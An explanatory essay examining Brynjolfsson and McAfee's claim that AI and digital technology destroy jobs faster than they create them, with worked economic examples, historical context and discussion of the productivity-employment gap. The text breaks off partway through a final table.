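# Does AI break the balance between job creation and job destruction? The argument of Brynjolfsson and McAfee

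## What did Brynjolfsson and McAfee claim?

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines save labour faster than people find new uses for it. The economist John Maynard Keynes warned of it under that name in 1930. For the rest of the century, most economists thought history had disproved the worry, since employment had grown even as machines took over threshing, weaving and welding.

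In October 2011, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that this reassuring record might be about to end. Brynjolfsson, an economist who now directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, was then director of MIT's Center for Digital Business, and McAfee was its associate director. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), they wrote that economists had been right for 200 years that new jobs would replace lost ones, and that more Americans had work at the end of each decade through the end of the twentieth century. But they argued that computers, robots and the artificial intelligence of the day were now taking over human skills faster than before.

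Over the next four years they restated the argument in a second book, a newspaper article and several interviews. Some versions are much stronger than others, and people who disagree about "the Brynjolfsson and McAfee claim" often have different versions in mind.

### Counting jobs lost and gained

Gross job creation is the number of jobs that opening and expanding workplaces add over a period, and gross job destruction is the number that disappear at workplaces that shrink or close. The official US series *Business Employment Dynamics* defines the net change in employment as the difference between them. Both numbers are large even in quiet times. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Summary* (2026) counted 7.8 million private-sector jobs gained and 7.2 million lost between September and December 2025. If "the balance" means the long-run pattern in which job creation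 matches or exceeds job destruction, a list of jobs that machines have taken, however long, cannot show that the balance has tipped.

Take an invented town with 1,600 adults, 1,000 of whom have a job in January. During the year a warehouse installs robots and cuts 60 jobs, and a department store closes, which costs another 40. A new clinic hires 70 people and a software firm takes on 40. Job destruction comes to 100, job creation to 110, and the net change to plus 10. Meanwhile 50 more adults have moved in. The employment-to-population ratio, which is the share of people in an age group who have a job, has therefore slipped from 62.5 to 61.2 per cent, although more people are working than before. (The national version, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis defines it, covers civilians outside institutions such as prisons.)

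Suppose also that the town's output rose by 5 per cent and its hours of work by 1 per cent. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, then rose by about 4 per cent. This rise may not be due to the robots alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that labour productivity reflects many influences, including technology, investment, the organisation of production and managerial skill.

Technological unemployment in the town would be the warehouse workers who stay jobless because nobody has found a new use for their labour. The store's 40 workers may have lost their jobs to a rival down the road. The totals are the same either way, which causes trouble throughout the debate because official counts sort jobs by whether a workplace grew or shrank, while Brynjolfsson and McAfee made a claim about the cause.

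### From an e-book to the Harvard Business Review

*Race Against the Machine* was a short e-book, about sixty pages according to Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2011), who reviewed it that November. American unemployment was still above 9 per cent, more than two years after the recession of 2007 to 2009 had officially ended. Some economists blamed weak demand, and others blamed a "Great Stagnation" in which innovation had slowed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee proposed nearly the opposite of stagnation, a "Great Restructuring" in which technology was racing ahead while skills and organisations lagged behind.

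Much of the book argues that digital technology is advancing quickly. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as their example of a task that computers could not take over. That year's contest for driverless vehicles seemed to support them, since the best entrant completed less than eight miles of a 150-mile desert course. Six years later Google announced that its modified cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with only minor human help. Brynjolfsson and McAfee explained the surprise with an old story in which the inventor of chess asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and so on. The amounts are unremarkable for the first half of the board and enormous after that. Brynjolfsson and McAfee counted from 1958, when US statisticians first recorded information technology as a category of business investment, and assumed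 that computing power doubles every 18 months. This put the 32nd doubling, halfway through the board's 64 squares, in 2006. The arithmetic is right, but the starting year is a convenient choice, and they admitted that nobody could date the halfway point precisely.

In a December 2012 New York Times article, they gave the argument its lasting name, the Great Decoupling. They wrote that output, productivity, jobs and typical incomes had risen together for decades after the Second World War, but that jobs and typical incomes were now lagging while output and productivity kept rising. McAfee presented the same four measures on his blog that week, in *The Great Decoupling of the US Economy* (2012).

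The journalist David Rotman gave the claim its starkest wording. In *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013), for MIT Technology Review, he reported that Brynjolfsson and McAfee believed technological change had been destroying jobs faster than it was creating them. Brynjolfsson came close to saying this himself in *Charting technology's new directions*, an interview published by the consulting firm McKinsey. He said that automation and job destruction were happening, but that job creation was not happening at the same pace. Taken literally, this means that total employment falls. But employment still grew, though slowly, from 2000 to 2007, the years the two emphasized most. It did fall after 2007, but that was during the worst recession since the war, which makes the separate effect of machines very hard to identify.

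*The Second Machine Age* (2014) repeated the argument but was much more optimistic overall. When Amy Bernstein and Anand Raman interviewed Brynjolfsson and McAfee for the Harvard Business Review in June 2015, published as *The Great Decoupling* (2015), the two men put more emphasis on incomes and the disappearance of jobs in the middle of the labour market. Brynjolfsson also conceded that productivity growth, one half of the decoupling, had been weak since the mid-2000s.

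### Three claims under one name

Their most modest claim, which both men held firmly throughout, is that digital technology leaves some workers worse off. In theory this can happen because no economic law guarantees that everyone gains from technical progress. In an invented example, output rises from 100 to 110 while the share that goes to wages falls from 65 to 55 per cent, so total wages fall from 65 to 60.5. In their first book they wrote that the losers could in principle be 90 per cent of the population or more. They also claimed that such losses had already happened in the United States, where the median household earned less after inflation in 2015 than in 1998. The theory is uncontroversial among economists, and the income figures are a matter of record, but whether technology explains those figures is a separate question.

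Brynjolfsson and McAfee also made a bolder claim, that technology held down total job growth in the 2000s, though they were vague about the size of the effect. Brynjolfsson told Rotman he was confident that technology lay behind both the healthy productivity figures and the weak job figures. The New York Times's October 2011 report on the e-book gave a more careful version, in which a faltering economy explained much of the job shortage and technology sharply magnified it. The December 2012 article likewise accepted that tax changes, other policies and globalisation mattered, and presented technology as one more driver. McAfee complained to Rotman that people underrated technology's role. In the Harvard Business Review interview, Brynjolfsson cited an estimate that competition from China explained about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment. He gave no comparable figure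 for technology, which makes it hard to say what evidence would have counted against his claim.

Their boldest claim is that job destruction may keep outpacing job creation, leaving an economy that permanently needs fewer people. The two men differed on this from each other and, at times, from their own earlier statements. In December 2011 Brynjolfsson told David Talbot, for MIT Technology Review's *"Tectonic Shifts" in Employment* (2011), that he did not believe the problem was permanent. Displaced workers would learn new skills, entrepreneurs would find uses for the old ones, wages would drop, or all of these would happen. A year later, he and McAfee wrote in the New York Times that the Great Decoupling "is not going to reverse course" and called for preparing for an economy that "just might not need a great deal of human labor". Six months after that, he told Rotman that he was not prepared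 to call the split between growth and jobs permanent. He did not know whether a recovery was possible, but he hoped it was.

McAfee was more pessimistic than Brynjolfsson, and more consistent. He wrote on his blog that he did not expect the four measures to converge again any time soon, and he told Rotman that he did not see the lost jobs coming back. He asked what anyone would need all the people for once all the science-fiction technologies were in use, but added that he would like to be wrong. Yet when the Harvard Business Review's editors asked in 2015 whether any jobs would remain for human beings, McAfee was the one who said yes. The claim about lasting job loss seems to be a warning that both men took seriously but neither was prepared to call a forecast.

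The New York Times article also conflates the decoupling of productivity and employment with a shortage of jobs. Even if the gap between productivity and employment never closes, there can be plenty of work. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and employment by 1 per cent, the gap between them widens every year, but the number of people at work still rises. The balance between job creation and job destruction tips only when employment shrinks or, on a looser standard, when it fails to keep up with the population.

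### Special skills and "ordinary" ones

The best-known passage of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument is in the first chapter of *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They wrote that there has "never been a better time" for workers who have special skills or a suitable education, since such people can use technology to create value and keep some of it. For workers with only "ordinary" skills, they wrote, there has "never been a worse time", because digital technologies are rapidly acquiring those skills.

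Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not define "special" or "ordinary" skills. They put "ordinary" in quotation marks, which may show unease with the term. Their description of who had the best prospects also changed. At the end of the 2011 book it was the "talented entrepreneur", while anybody competing with machines had the worst prospects. In 2014 it was the worker with special skills or the right education, and in 2015 Brynjolfsson spoke of "special technological skills or education". These descriptions point to different groups, such as entrepreneurs, graduates and programmers, and a technology could easily help one group and hurt another.

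There are at least two ways to distinguish special skills from ordinary ones, and they classify some jobs differently. One is by schooling, so that special skills are those that graduates have. Brynjolfsson and McAfee relied on this version when they cited the wage gap between Americans with and without a degree. The other is by what machines can do, so that a skill is ordinary if computers are acquiring it. This fits the reason they gave for their prediction, but it makes some modest jobs safe. In 2011 they judged that gardeners and restaurant busboys were in no danger soon, because robots of the time had poor motor skills and tended to fall down stairs. In a 2012 blog post, McAfee expected computers to move into jobs that require a lot of skill or education. A lawyer's skills are therefore special and a busboy's ordinary if we go by schooling, but it could be the reverse if we go by what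 machines can do.

The machine version, which predicts that computers will devalue ordinary skills, is also close to true by definition if "ordinary" means "whatever computers are learning to do". It is then informative only through the skills it lists. In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee listed high-end creativity, dealing with other people's emotions, and physical dexterity, and warned that machines were making inroads on all three. They did not say what "better" and "worse" measure. Pay, the chance of finding a job, and standing relative to other workers can all move in different directions, so anyone testing the claim against wage data or experiments with newer AI has to choose among these meanings first.

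In a 2014 World Economic Forum video, *What does the second machine age mean for our jobs?*, Brynjolfsson said it was not clear whether the new technologies would complement people or crowd them out. A machine complements workers when it makes their remaining tasks more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does their tasks instead.

### Bounty and spread

Despite this, they were not pessimistic about technology. *The Second Machine Age* describes two economic consequences of digital progress, bounty and spread. Bounty is the growth in the volume, variety and quality of what people can consume, and the fall in its cost. Spread is the widening of differences between people in wealth, income, mobility and other measures of economic success. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected both to grow, with spread accelerating unless governments intervened.

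Neither definition mentions the number of jobs. In Chapter 1 of the book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee forecast that companies will have less need for "some kinds of workers" and that progress will leave some people behind, perhaps many. The chapter does not forecast an overall shortage of work. A reader of that chapter alone would think their subject was inequality.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee based their confidence about bounty mainly on a comparison with the steam engine. Steam multiplied muscle power and, after much misery, made almost everyone richer. Computers multiply mental power, which matters at least as much for progress, so they should have a similar effect. They also argued that digital goods such as songs and software are naturally abundant, because each copy is perfect and costs almost nothing to make. McAfee liked to point out, as in the interview *When Machines Do Your Job* (2012),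 that the billionaire Warren Buffett has no better access to Google than an unemployed person. Official output figures miss much of this abundance, because a free encyclopaedia such as Wikipedia adds nothing to GDP.

The comparison with steam is awkward for the rest of their case, though, because the first machine age raised both output and the demand for labour. McAfee said in 2015 that the second was continuing the trend of abundance "but not of ever-greater labor demand". Brynjolfsson and McAfee therefore relied on the precedent for output but set it aside for employment and pay. That may be correct, since a technology that replaces thought need not affect jobs as one that replaced muscle did, but it needs a separate argument. Theirs is about the speed of change and how many human skills are now within reach of machines.

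Brynjolfsson and McAfee also did not see fewer jobs as a disaster in itself. Brynjolfsson told McKinsey that the purpose of economic progress is to produce more wealth with less work, provided that people find a way to share it. He called the good outcome "digital Athens", in which machines do the work that slaves did in the ancient city and citizens have time for politics and art. When McAfee was asked in 2012 whether he could see any sign of it, he said no, because the people with the most leisure were mostly unemployed or underemployed, and the best paid were working longer hours.

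They proposed conventional remedies. In 2015 McAfee listed better schooling, infrastructure, support for new businesses, easier immigration and public money for basic research, and Brynjolfsson urged companies to combine people with machines in new ways, which he called racing with the machine. It is less clear how much they expected these measures to achieve. In their joint article of December 2012, they recommended investing in infrastructure, reforming education and encouraging entrepreneurs, and said these steps could greatly improve workers' prospects in the short run. But in a blog post the same week, McAfee wrote that he believed even deeper changes to the educational and entrepreneurial systems would not reverse the decoupling.

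## Why would new jobs replace lost ones, and how could that fail?

Economists usually expect new jobs to replace lost ones because of what they call the compensation argument. If a machine lets a firm make the same goods with fewer people, somebody saves money and will probably spend it on something that takes work to produce.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee set out to answer an argument that a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences made in 1987. The panel's report, *Technology and Employment*, describes three ways in which employment recovers. First, where firms compete, lower production costs lead to lower prices and higher sales, and firms need workers to produce the extra output. Second, if customers do not want much more of the cheaper good, they can spend the money they save on other things, and the industries that supply those things hire. Third, new technology leads to entirely new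 products, and the industries that make them need staff. Economists now often describe this third effect in terms of tasks, with machines taking over some while new ones appear for people. The panel believed that these gains had always outweighed the fall in labour needed per unit of output, and would continue to do so for the foreseeable future.

Kiva Systems' warehouse robots are an example of the effect on sales. According to MIT Technology Review, a warehouse with the robots could handle up to four times as many orders as one without them. Kiva's founder, Mick Mountz, had previously worked at Webvan, an online grocer that spent $120 to ship a $100 order and went bust. Cheaper handling can save jobs as well as remove them, because a company with costs that high will not survive. Mountz doubted that his robots had put many people out of work. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but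 his customers were growing so quickly that some could not hire fast enough.

When a product becomes cheaper, the money customers save can replace lost jobs by paying for work in other industries. Suppose that 100 people make cloth and wages are the only cost. A new loom doubles what each worker makes in an hour, and competition halves the price. If customers respond by buying 41 per cent more cloth, 71 workers can make it all and 29 lose their jobs. But customers now spend 29 per cent less on cloth, which frees enough money to pay 29 people in other trades at the same wage. If customers instead buy four times as much cloth, the industry needs 200 workers, but spending on cloth doubles, so other trades lose enough revenue to pay 100 workers. Total employment stays the same in both cases, and everyone can consume more for the same amount of work.

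That result holds only if customers spend what they save, the things they buy need as much labour as cloth did, and the 29 weavers can do the other jobs at a wage they will accept. If the cloth makers face little competition and keep their prices up, the savings go to the owners, and the result depends on what the owners do with the money.

People who overlook all this commit what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so any work a machine does is lost to people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee knew this objection. In slides for a talk, Brynjolfsson (2017) listed the fallacy and "the argument from history" as the reasons for doubting his own thesis, and quoted the 1987 panel's explanation of how lower prices raise sales. But some people use the phrase to dismiss any worry about machines and jobs. That goes too far, because even though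 the amount of work is not fixed, it may not grow by enough, and the new work may not go to people.

### The long record

The argument from history is probably the stronger of the two. In 1900, 41 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture, and by 2000 only 2 per cent did. If no other work had replaced those farm jobs, well over a third of the workforce would have been idle in 2000, but unemployment that year was about 4 per cent. Manufacturing's share of employment also fell, from 30 per cent after the Second World War to around 10 per cent by 2013, partly because of automation.

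Meanwhile, the share of American adults in paid work had risen for most of the previous 125 years, according to the final report of an MIT task force on the future of work (Autor, Mindell and Reynolds, 2020). Much of that increase came from women moving out of unpaid work at home, so it is not a clean measure of technology's effect. Still, the economy created paid jobs for them and for the people leaving the farms. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, writing for Project Syndicate (2014), noted that unemployment has also shown no sharply rising trend in two hundred years of innovation.

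Lawrence Katz, a labour economist at Harvard who has studied technology and jobs over several centuries, told MIT Technology Review in 2013 that "we never have run out of jobs". He knew of no historical pattern in which technological change reduced the number of jobs over an extended period. But he thought the adjustment could be painful, since workers can take decades to acquire the expertise that new kinds of jobs require. He said the United States did well in the early 1900s partly because secondary schooling spread just as farm jobs were disappearing. Katz expected the old pattern to hold, but he allowed that digital technology might be different and that history might not be a useful guide.

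His caution is justified, because the record covers one long period in which people could always do something that machines could not. Farm workers moved to factories, and factory workers moved to offices, shops and hospitals. This record is good evidence that compensation works while there is such work to move to, but much weaker evidence that there always will be.

### Two centuries of warnings

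For about as long as there have been factories, people have warned that new jobs would not replace lost ones. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee start with the Luddites, the English textile workers who protested against spinning frames and power looms in the 1810s, and put Karl Marx on the same side of the debate.

The history of the power loom weakens the pessimists' case. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, dates the takeoff of American cotton consumption to the introduction of the power loom there in 1814. Output per worker in cotton textiles then grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1820 to 1900, but the industry still hired rapidly. The jobs did not necessarily go to the people whose trade the machines had ruined, so a Luddite could have been right to fear for his livelihood even if he was wrong to expect fewer jobs. Katz has described how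 less skilled factory workers displaced highly skilled artisans in the mid-nineteenth century.

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, called technological unemployment a "new disease". Brynjolfsson quoted that line on one of his 2017 slides, but the quotation ends two sentences before Keynes's verdict that it was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Keynes noted that American factory output per head rose by 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, and he thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might within his lifetime need only a quarter of the effort they then took. He concluded that people would be four to eight times richer in a hundred years, and he worried mainly about how they would fill their time.

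The fear returned in the United States after the recession of 1960 and 1961. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) quotes a magazine article from the time, which said that new industries used to hire far more people than they put out of work, but that many of the latest ones did not. *Race Against the Machine* makes much the same argument.

In March 1964, 35 activists and academics, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson an open letter called *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). They argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, would lead to almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. They noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1961, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent throughout the decade. They estimated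 that over 8 million people wanted jobs, against an official count of 4 million that left out people who had given up looking for work. The underlying cause, they wrote, was that machines were becoming more capable faster than many people could keep pace. They recommended giving every family an adequate income as a right.

Johnson set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. As the economist Bill Mitchell recounts in *Automation and full employment*, government stimulus had brought unemployment down again before the commission finished its work. Unemployment was below 4 per cent when its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), came out. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) singles out the report's best-known sentence, "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The open letter had mistaken a shortage of spending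 for a shortage of work. This is an uncomfortable precedent for *Race Against the Machine*, which also came out when unemployment was high, though it does not show that the book's diagnosis is wrong.

The 1987 panel also wrote after a deep recession, but reached the opposite conclusion to the open letter. It attributed much of the job displacement of the previous seven years to imports, weak exports, the budget deficit and the strong dollar. It argued that American firms would lose more jobs by adopting technology slowly, because foreign rivals would undercut them. It still expected some people to face "painful and costly adjustments", and wanted them to have better retraining, help with job searches and advance notice of layoffs. The panel also warned that most forecasts of how technology would affect particular industries and occupations deserved considerable scepticism.

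Economists' confidence may also have come partly from their models rather than from evidence. Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, argues that until recently the core models of economics made the threat to jobs hard to study at all. He thinks newer models give reason to take a fall in the demand for labour more seriously.

Anyone who argues that this time is different therefore has to say why new jobs would not replace the lost ones. In Chapter 11 of *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee proposed three possible reasons. Customers might not want enough of what machines make cheaper, change might come too fast for workers to adapt, or some people's labour might be worth too little to live on.

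### What if people do not want more?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each one per cent fall in price. Demand is elastic if this number is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1. Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave lighting as an example of inelastic demand. Artificial light became much cheaper over two centuries, but people did not want enough extra light to keep their spending on it from falling.

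The elasticity determines what happens to jobs in the industry that automates. Write A for output per hour of work and e for the elasticity. The number of workers needed is the quantity sold divided by A. If the wage stays the same and the price falls in step with labour cost, the price is proportional to 1/A. The quantity sold is then proportional to A raised to the power e, and dividing by A gives

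labour needed ∝ A^(e − 1)

When productivity doubles, an industry keeps 71 per cent of its jobs if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, as in the cloth example. It keeps all of them if the elasticity is 1, and has twice as many if it is 2. The formula leaves out population growth, imports and rising incomes, which all matter in practice.

Bessen derived the same rule and applied it to two centuries of American industry to explain why textiles, steel and cars added workers for many decades as they became more productive, then lost workers as productivity kept rising. In 1958 the American cotton and synthetic weaving industry had over 300,000 production workers, and in 2011 it had 16,000. Steel went from over 500,000 to 100,000. Trade explains part of the decline, particularly since the 1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

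Bessen's explanation is that the elasticity falls as a good becomes cheaper. When cloth is very expensive, most people own one set of clothes, and a lower price leads them to buy a second set, then sheets, then curtains. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making it took over three times as much labour. Once people have about as much cloth as they can use, a further price cut sells hardly any more, and each improvement in the machinery reduces the number of jobs. He made rough estimates of the elasticity at the start and end of his data. The last column applies the formula to a one per cent rise in productivity.

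| Industry | Year | Elasticity of demand | Change in jobs for a 1 per cent rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1810 | 2.13 | +1.1 per cent |
| Cotton | 1995 | 0.02 | −1.0 per cent |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +2.5 per cent |
| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −0.8 per cent |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +5.8 per cent |
| Cars | 2007 | 0.15 | −0.9 per cent |

These figures are good evidence that inelastic demand can eliminate most of an industry's jobs, but not that it can do the same to a whole economy, because the customers who stopped buying more cloth spent their money on other things. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, draws the same distinction. He expects automation to shrink some industries and expand others, forcing workers into difficult moves between them but perhaps not causing mass unemployment. For example, people can eat only so much, so agriculture lost nearly all its share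 of American employment, but total employment kept growing.

Inelastic demand could cause lasting unemployment only if people had as much as they wanted of everything at once. Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative ones, which we satisfy only by being ahead of our neighbours. He thought that relative needs might be insatiable but absolute needs were not, and that people might fulfil their absolute needs much sooner than anyone expected.

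But the result would not look much like unemployment, at least if people share the income. Keynes expected everyone to work less, perhaps fifteen hours a week, because they would prefer free time to more goods, and people who choose shorter hours for that reason are not jobless. There is also little sign that people in rich countries are reaching that point. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* says the long fall in working hours ended in the 1980s, and blames the well-off for taking most of the productivity gains since then. That reading suggests that most people have not yet had the chance to find out whether they would stop wanting more.

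Bessen limits his argument to the next ten or twenty years because demand may not save jobs indefinitely. Demand for health care or financial services may be elastic now, but if AI makes them much cheaper, these markets could become saturated, as the cloth market did. He also points out that elasticity is irrelevant if a machine does an entire job, since even a fourfold rise in demand for a service creates no jobs if the service takes no human labour. Automation of entire jobs used to be very rare. Bessen followed the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. In every other case, machines took over some of the tasks or the occupation declined for another reason.

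### What if change is too fast?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's second possibility is that the economy creates new work, but displaced people cannot move into it quickly enough. This is almost word for word Keynes's definition of technological unemployment, and it is close to the complaint in the 1964 letter.

A standard model of unemployment gives a way to put numbers on it. Each month a fraction s of people with jobs lose them, and a fraction f of people without jobs find one. Unemployment stops changing when the number of people losing jobs equals the number finding them, and this happens when the unemployment rate is

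s / (s + f)

If 1.5 per cent of workers lose their jobs each month and 30 per cent of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 0.015 / 0.315, or 4.8 per cent. If new technology doubles the rate of job loss to 3 per cent a month and the unemployed find work as quickly as before, unemployment settles at 0.03 / 0.33, or 9.1 per cent. In a workforce of 1,000 people, about 14 lose a job and 14 find one each month in the first case, and about 27 lose a job and 27 find one in the second. Job gains match job losses in both cases, so comparing the two would not show that unemployment had nearly doubled.

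Unemployment depends on the ratio of s to f, so halving the job-finding rate from 30 to 15 per cent has the same effect as doubling the job-loss rate. The 1987 panel found that 20 to 30 per cent of displaced workers lacked basic skills, and that these workers often stayed unemployed longer and took significant pay cuts to find work. A wave of automation that affects such workers could raise unemployment by lowering f, even if s changes little.

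The main reason for doubt, though, is the size of the increase in the example. The National Academies panel estimated that a little over 1 million experienced American workers a year lost their jobs permanently between 1979 and 1983, from all causes and not just technology. About 100 million Americans had jobs then, so roughly 0.08 per cent of them lost one this way each month. If machines displaced another million people a year, and these people took the usual three months or so to find work, unemployment in the example would rise from 4.8 to about 5 per cent. If they took ten months instead, it would rise by about 0.8 percentage points. For job losses alone to raise unemployment to 9.1 per cent, machines would have to displace an extra 1.5 per cent of workers every month, or 18 per cent a year. The decline of farming took a century and displaced workers far more slowly.

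The panel also argued that firms generally adopt new technology gradually, so it affects jobs more slowly than, say, a sudden change in the exchange rate. It added that labour productivity would be growing faster if American technological change had sped up, but growth over the previous decade had been well below the post-war average. Productivity growth is still a sensible test of claims that technological change has sped up, including later ones.

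Bessen objects that faster change does not necessarily destroy more jobs. In an industry with elastic demand, faster improvement lowers prices and increases hiring sooner. Speed makes the losses worse only where demand is already inelastic. One could reply that the new jobs may still need different people in different places, and that this is the problem Brynjolfsson and McAfee had in mind. Bessen accepts this, and expects retraining and moving to be highly disruptive even if total employment stays high.

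If the job-loss rate in the example went back to 1.5 per cent a month, nine-tenths of the extra unemployment would be gone within six months. That is too optimistic for real workers, since people who have been out of work for a long time often find it harder to get hired, and some stop looking and are no longer counted as unemployed. Still, in the model, the extra unemployment would be permanent only if machines kept displacing people at the higher rate year after year and workers and firms got no faster at adapting. The exponential growth in computing power that Brynjolfsson and McAfee emphasised does not show that this will happen, because computers can double in power on a fixed schedule without putting a growing share of people out of work each year.

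### What if the wage is too low to live on?

Economists also answer worries about unemployment by pointing out that wages can fall. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, a paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, uses an old distinction from John Hicks. An innovation is labour-saving if employers want less labour afterwards at the same wage, and labour-augmenting if they want more. After a labour-saving innovation, some people are out of work at the old wage, but in a simple market the wage drops until employers want to hire everybody again. Unemployment can last in such a market only if something stops the wage from falling far enough.

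Brynjolfsson and McAfee's third possibility is that the wage at which employers want to hire a person is below what that person needs to live on, will accept, or can legally take. They imagined a wage of a dollar an hour for some workers, and thought that many people in rich countries would refuse such a job and that society should not force them to take it.

Suppose an inspector checks 30 machine parts an hour, and a camera system does the job equally well for 50 cents a part. No employer will pay the inspector more than $15 an hour. When the camera's cost falls to 20 cents a part, the limit is $6, which is less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. At 5 cents it is $1.50. The inspector is as good at the job as ever, and the factory may be checking far more parts than before. She will leave if she can find better-paid work, but if machines have pushed down the pay in every job she could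 do, none will be worth taking.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought that winner-take-all markets could push some earnings even lower. In these markets, a small lead in quality brings nearly all the sales because everybody can buy from the best producer. Before recordings, the tenth-best singer in the country could make a living in a town that the best one never visited. Recordings cost almost nothing to copy, so now everyone can listen to the best singer, and the tenth-best may have no audience at any price. Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave the example that people would rather pay to hear Mick Jagger sing "Satisfaction" than hear the two of them sing it for free. The going wage for less popular performers is effectively zero. Software works similarly. MIT Technology Review gave the example of someone who writes a program to prepare tax returns and might earn millions or billions while countless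 accountants lose their work.

One objection is that most work cannot be copied at no cost, as a recording can. Every town still needs its own barbers and nurses, including those of ordinary skill, and jobs like these make up a large part of the economy. Singers who cannot sell records can become music teachers. If enough people move into the remaining jobs, pay there will fall too, but they will still have work.

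Another objection is that the winners have to spend their gains somewhere, and their spending employs people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had already tried to answer this in 2011. In a passage of *Race Against the Machine* that Econlib quotes, they suggested that highly paid workers might take more leisure or save their extra income while less skilled workers lost their jobs, so that total demand, and even total output, would fall. This is possible, but it fits poorly with the Great Decoupling, in which output was supposedly growing robustly. Governments also know how to treat this kind of shortfall. The stimulus of the mid-1960s successfully treated one while the country was debating cybernation.

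The most serious objection is that the inspector competes with the camera only in the task the camera does. Autor argues in his 2015 article that journalists and even experts overstate how far machines substitute for people, and ignore how much machines raise the value of the work that remains. If the factory now checks ten times as many parts, someone has to decide what to do about the faulty ones, and that person is worth more to the factory than before. This has been the usual outcome for two centuries, and it is a better reason for optimism than the fact that wages can fall.

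It is an observation about the machines people have built so far, though, not a law. In *Paradox of Abundance*, Autor takes the other possibility seriously. He points out that most people's main source of income is their own labour, which is valuable because it is scarce. If cheap and abundant machines could do the same work, society would be richer, but people who owned no capital might struggle to earn a living. The country could afford to support them. Governments could top up low wages, for example, so that someone whose work was worth $6 an hour to an employer earned $15. That could keep people in work, but their living would then depend on voters agreeing to pay for it every year.

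Low wages are the failure most likely to last. Slow adjustment ends when the upheaval does, and inelastic demand would have to affect nearly everything people buy to last, which might not be a misfortune. Nothing similar limits how long wages can stay too low. The inspector cannot wait for wages to recover, because the camera keeps getting cheaper, and retraining helps only if there is other work where the cost of machines does not determine the wage. Brynjolfsson and McAfee considered the extreme case in a thought experiment about androids that could do any human job. Short of that, machines would have to become cheaper than people at most work people can do, including the jobs in care, shops and kitchens that have so far taken in people who lost other work.

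## Did jobs and productivity come apart, and did the gap last?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's evidence that the economy had already begun failing to replace lost jobs came largely from one chart. It compares the growth of US labour productivity and private-sector employment since 1947. The two lines stay close together for half a century. From 2000, as MIT Technology Review described it, productivity keeps climbing while employment "suddenly wilts", and by 2011 there is a wide gap. Brynjolfsson and McAfee called this gap "the jaws of the snake".

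The government's payroll survey counted about 38 million private-sector jobs in 1947, 111 million in 2000 and 110 million in 2011. Employment therefore grew to about 2.9 times its 1947 level by 2000, then fell slightly by 2011. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 per cent a year since 1947. It had roughly tripled by 2000 and quadrupled by 2011.

Part-time work does not explain the gap. *Before blaming the robots* (2014) measured employment in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time jobs as one, and found that employment and productivity still diverged after decades of moving together. The date of the split is less certain. The magazine put it at 2000, while Brynjolfsson told McKinsey that the trends began to separate in the late 1990s. He dated the trouble with median income to the 1980s.

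### Did employers destroy more jobs than they created?

Jobs and productivity diverged between 2000 and 2011. Private employment fell by about 1.4 million, or just over 1 per cent, so job destruction must have exceeded job creation. But employers were adding and cutting roughly 7 or 8 million jobs every quarter, or more than 300 million each way over the eleven years, so destruction exceeded creation by less than half of 1 per cent.

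Even that margin depends on the two dates. Conversable Economist objected that 2000 was an unfair starting point, because the dot-com bubble had pushed employment to a level that could not last. The end date, 2011, came soon after the recession. Private employment had reached about 116 million in 2007, and the whole net loss came after that. By 2012 private employment was back above its 2000 level, and total employment, which includes government, rose from 132.6 million in December 2000 to 135.6 million in May 2013.

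Brynjolfsson had better evidence than the 2011 figure. He told Bernstein and Raman that job growth had been weak throughout the 2000s, even while the economy was expanding, and the payroll figures support him. Private employment grew by about 4 per cent in the seven years to 2007, against about 20 per cent in the seven years before 2000. The population aged 16 and over grew by roughly 13 per cent between 2000 and 2011. By the looser standard that job creation should keep up with population, the shortfall was large. David Autor, who doubted that computers were responsible, agreed that there had been "a great sag in employment beginning in 2000" but said nobody knew the cause.

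### What the starting year does to the gap

The slowdown in hiring was real, but the size of the gap on the chart depends partly on how economists draw such charts. Suppose productivity in an invented country grows by 2 per cent a year for forty years, while jobs grow by 3 per cent a year for the first twenty years and 1 per cent after that.

| | Year 0 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, year 0 = 100 | 100 | 149 | 221 |
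| Jobs, year 0 = 100 | 100 | 181 | 220 |
| Productivity, year 20 = 100 | 67 | 100 | 149 |
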